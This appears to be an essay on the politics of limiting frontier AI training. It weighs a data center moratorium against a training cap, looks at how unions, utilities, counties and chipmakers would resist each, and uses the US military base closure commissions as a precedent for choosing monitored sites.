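A ban on new data centers would probably slow frontier training less than it slowed construction. If a company replaced a third of its chips with new ones that did twice as much computing for the same power, it would gain a third more computing without any new buildings. It could also move chips from inference to training, so ordinary users might notice the shortage before researchers did. A long national ban would still slow the growth of computing considerably, because companies could add much more by both building and upgrading than by upgrading alone.

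Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* opposes moratoriums for another reason, arguing that they would probably concentrate wealth further. The change in rents fits this argument, since owners of existing data centers gain when others cannot build.

Data center opponents and AI safety advocates don't always get along. Water use is the most common complaint about data centers, but many safety advocates share the view in Understanding AI that opponents greatly exaggerate it. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could destroy humanity, went to a joint protest in Britain and called most of the speeches "frankly dumb." On the other side, the writer Brian Merchant said Sanders' warnings about human survival alienated some people on the labor left. A reader who replied to Purser was more hopeful, comparing the bill to the movement for more housing, in which developers,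 libertarians and socialists cooperate despite disliking one another.

Purser also feared that a moratorium led by progressives would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. That now looks less likely, because the Republican governor of Texas has since ordered a pause and voters in many kinds of places have chosen to limit data centers.

Losing union support is a more serious drawback. Building unions have little reason to oppose a training limit but a very strong reason to oppose a construction moratorium. They also have the most influence with Democratic legislators, whose votes a training limit would probably need. A safety group that campaigns for a moratorium gives the electricians' union a reason to treat it as an opponent. The group may gain local activists, but many of them will lose interest once a developer leaves their town. If the group mainly wants a training limit, this looks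 like a poor trade, unless it thinks a moratorium has a real chance of passing and can force a deal.

### Ways to weaken resistance

**Permitting inference** would do the most to keep landlords, utilities and counties from opposing the limits, because data centers could keep operating and paying for themselves. It would do less to win over chipmakers. It also depends on whether inspectors can tell training from inference, and Barnett says the methods for this have to advance beyond prototypes. If rival countries didn't trust those methods, governments might have to switch chips off, which would threaten almost everyone in the table. The same problem would arise if a company had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, because governments would then have to control who ran it. The exemption is therefore easier to offer before such a model exists. It also has a long-term drawback,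 since people would keep becoming more dependent on AI.

Minimum-bill contracts would protect a utility if a training limit left a data center idle, provided the customer could still pay. But they can't replace the growth a utility would lose if companies stopped ordering new sites. They also move the loss to the AI company, which gives it more reason to fight the limit.

Unions have supported some conditions on construction in return for labor standards, but not a halt. A training limit that lets companies keep building wouldn't directly put union members out of work, so promising union labor on new sites might be enough to keep the building trades unions neutral.

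Governments could afford to compensate some groups but not others. Paying the median union construction wage for a year to all 600 members out of data-center work in the earlier example of a union local would cost about $49 million. Loudoun County would need about $290 million to cover a year without new equipment. But Nvidia earned $77.5 billion in operating income in a single quarter, and no government is likely to replace even a small part of that. Germany's 2020 law to end coal power offered similar compensation, with about €40 billion for coal regions and €4.35 billion for two power companies. Workers and counties might still doubt an American promise, because a later Congress could stop paying.

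**Gradual introduction** of the limits would give makers of turbines and cooling systems several years to finish their existing orders and plan for fewer new ones. But AI developers could use the same years to lobby for repeal or to rush through training runs before the law forbids them. Barnett also warns that nobody knows how to recognize the point at which restraint becomes impossible, so limits introduced slowly could take full effect too late.

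Governments could reduce the coalition's resistance by setting the first cap slightly above the largest training runs now under way. Nobody would have to stop a current project, and investors would know that much larger runs were unlikely to be legal. Developers would still object, since they plan to grow past any such cap. But the longer governments wait, the more data centers there will be whose owners are counting on that growth.

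### The precedent of military base closures

The United States has overcome scattered local interests before. In 1977 Congress made it much harder for the Pentagon to close large military bases, and it closed no major ones for about a decade. Almost everyone in Congress agreed that the country had too many bases, but each member defended the ones in their own state or district.

In 1988 Congress gave an independent commission the choice of which military bases to close, and it used commissions again in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. In the later rounds, the Pentagon proposed a list of closures based on published criteria, and the commission held hearings and could change the list. The president had to accept or reject the whole list, and an accepted list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days. A representative could vote against the list and tell voters it was to save the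 local base, even though the base would still close. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against overturning the list.

The five rounds of military base closures shut more than 350 installations, and the Pentagon estimates that they save about $12 billion a year. Communities got help with planning and often took over the land. But the 2005 round cost about $35 billion, up from an original estimate of $21 billion, and Congress has since refused the Pentagon's requests for another round.

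A similar commission would be less useful for passing a training limit. The government owned the bases and could close them without taking anything from a private company, whereas AI developers could sue over a limit. Before creating the commissions, Congress had also agreed in principle that some bases had to close, and it has no such agreement about AI. Most importantly, the commissions dealt with opponents in many separate places, none of which could defeat the whole list of closures. A training limit would fall mainly on a handful of very rich companies and their chip supplier, which already lobby nationally and would have only one rule to defeat.

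The precedent fits one part of Barnett's plan better. If all large clusters of chips had to move into monitored data centers, someone would have to choose which sites qualified, and every county and landlord with a data center would want its site on the list. Congress could have a commission choose the sites and then vote to accept or reject the whole list, so that members couldn't trade their votes on AI safety for a data center at home.
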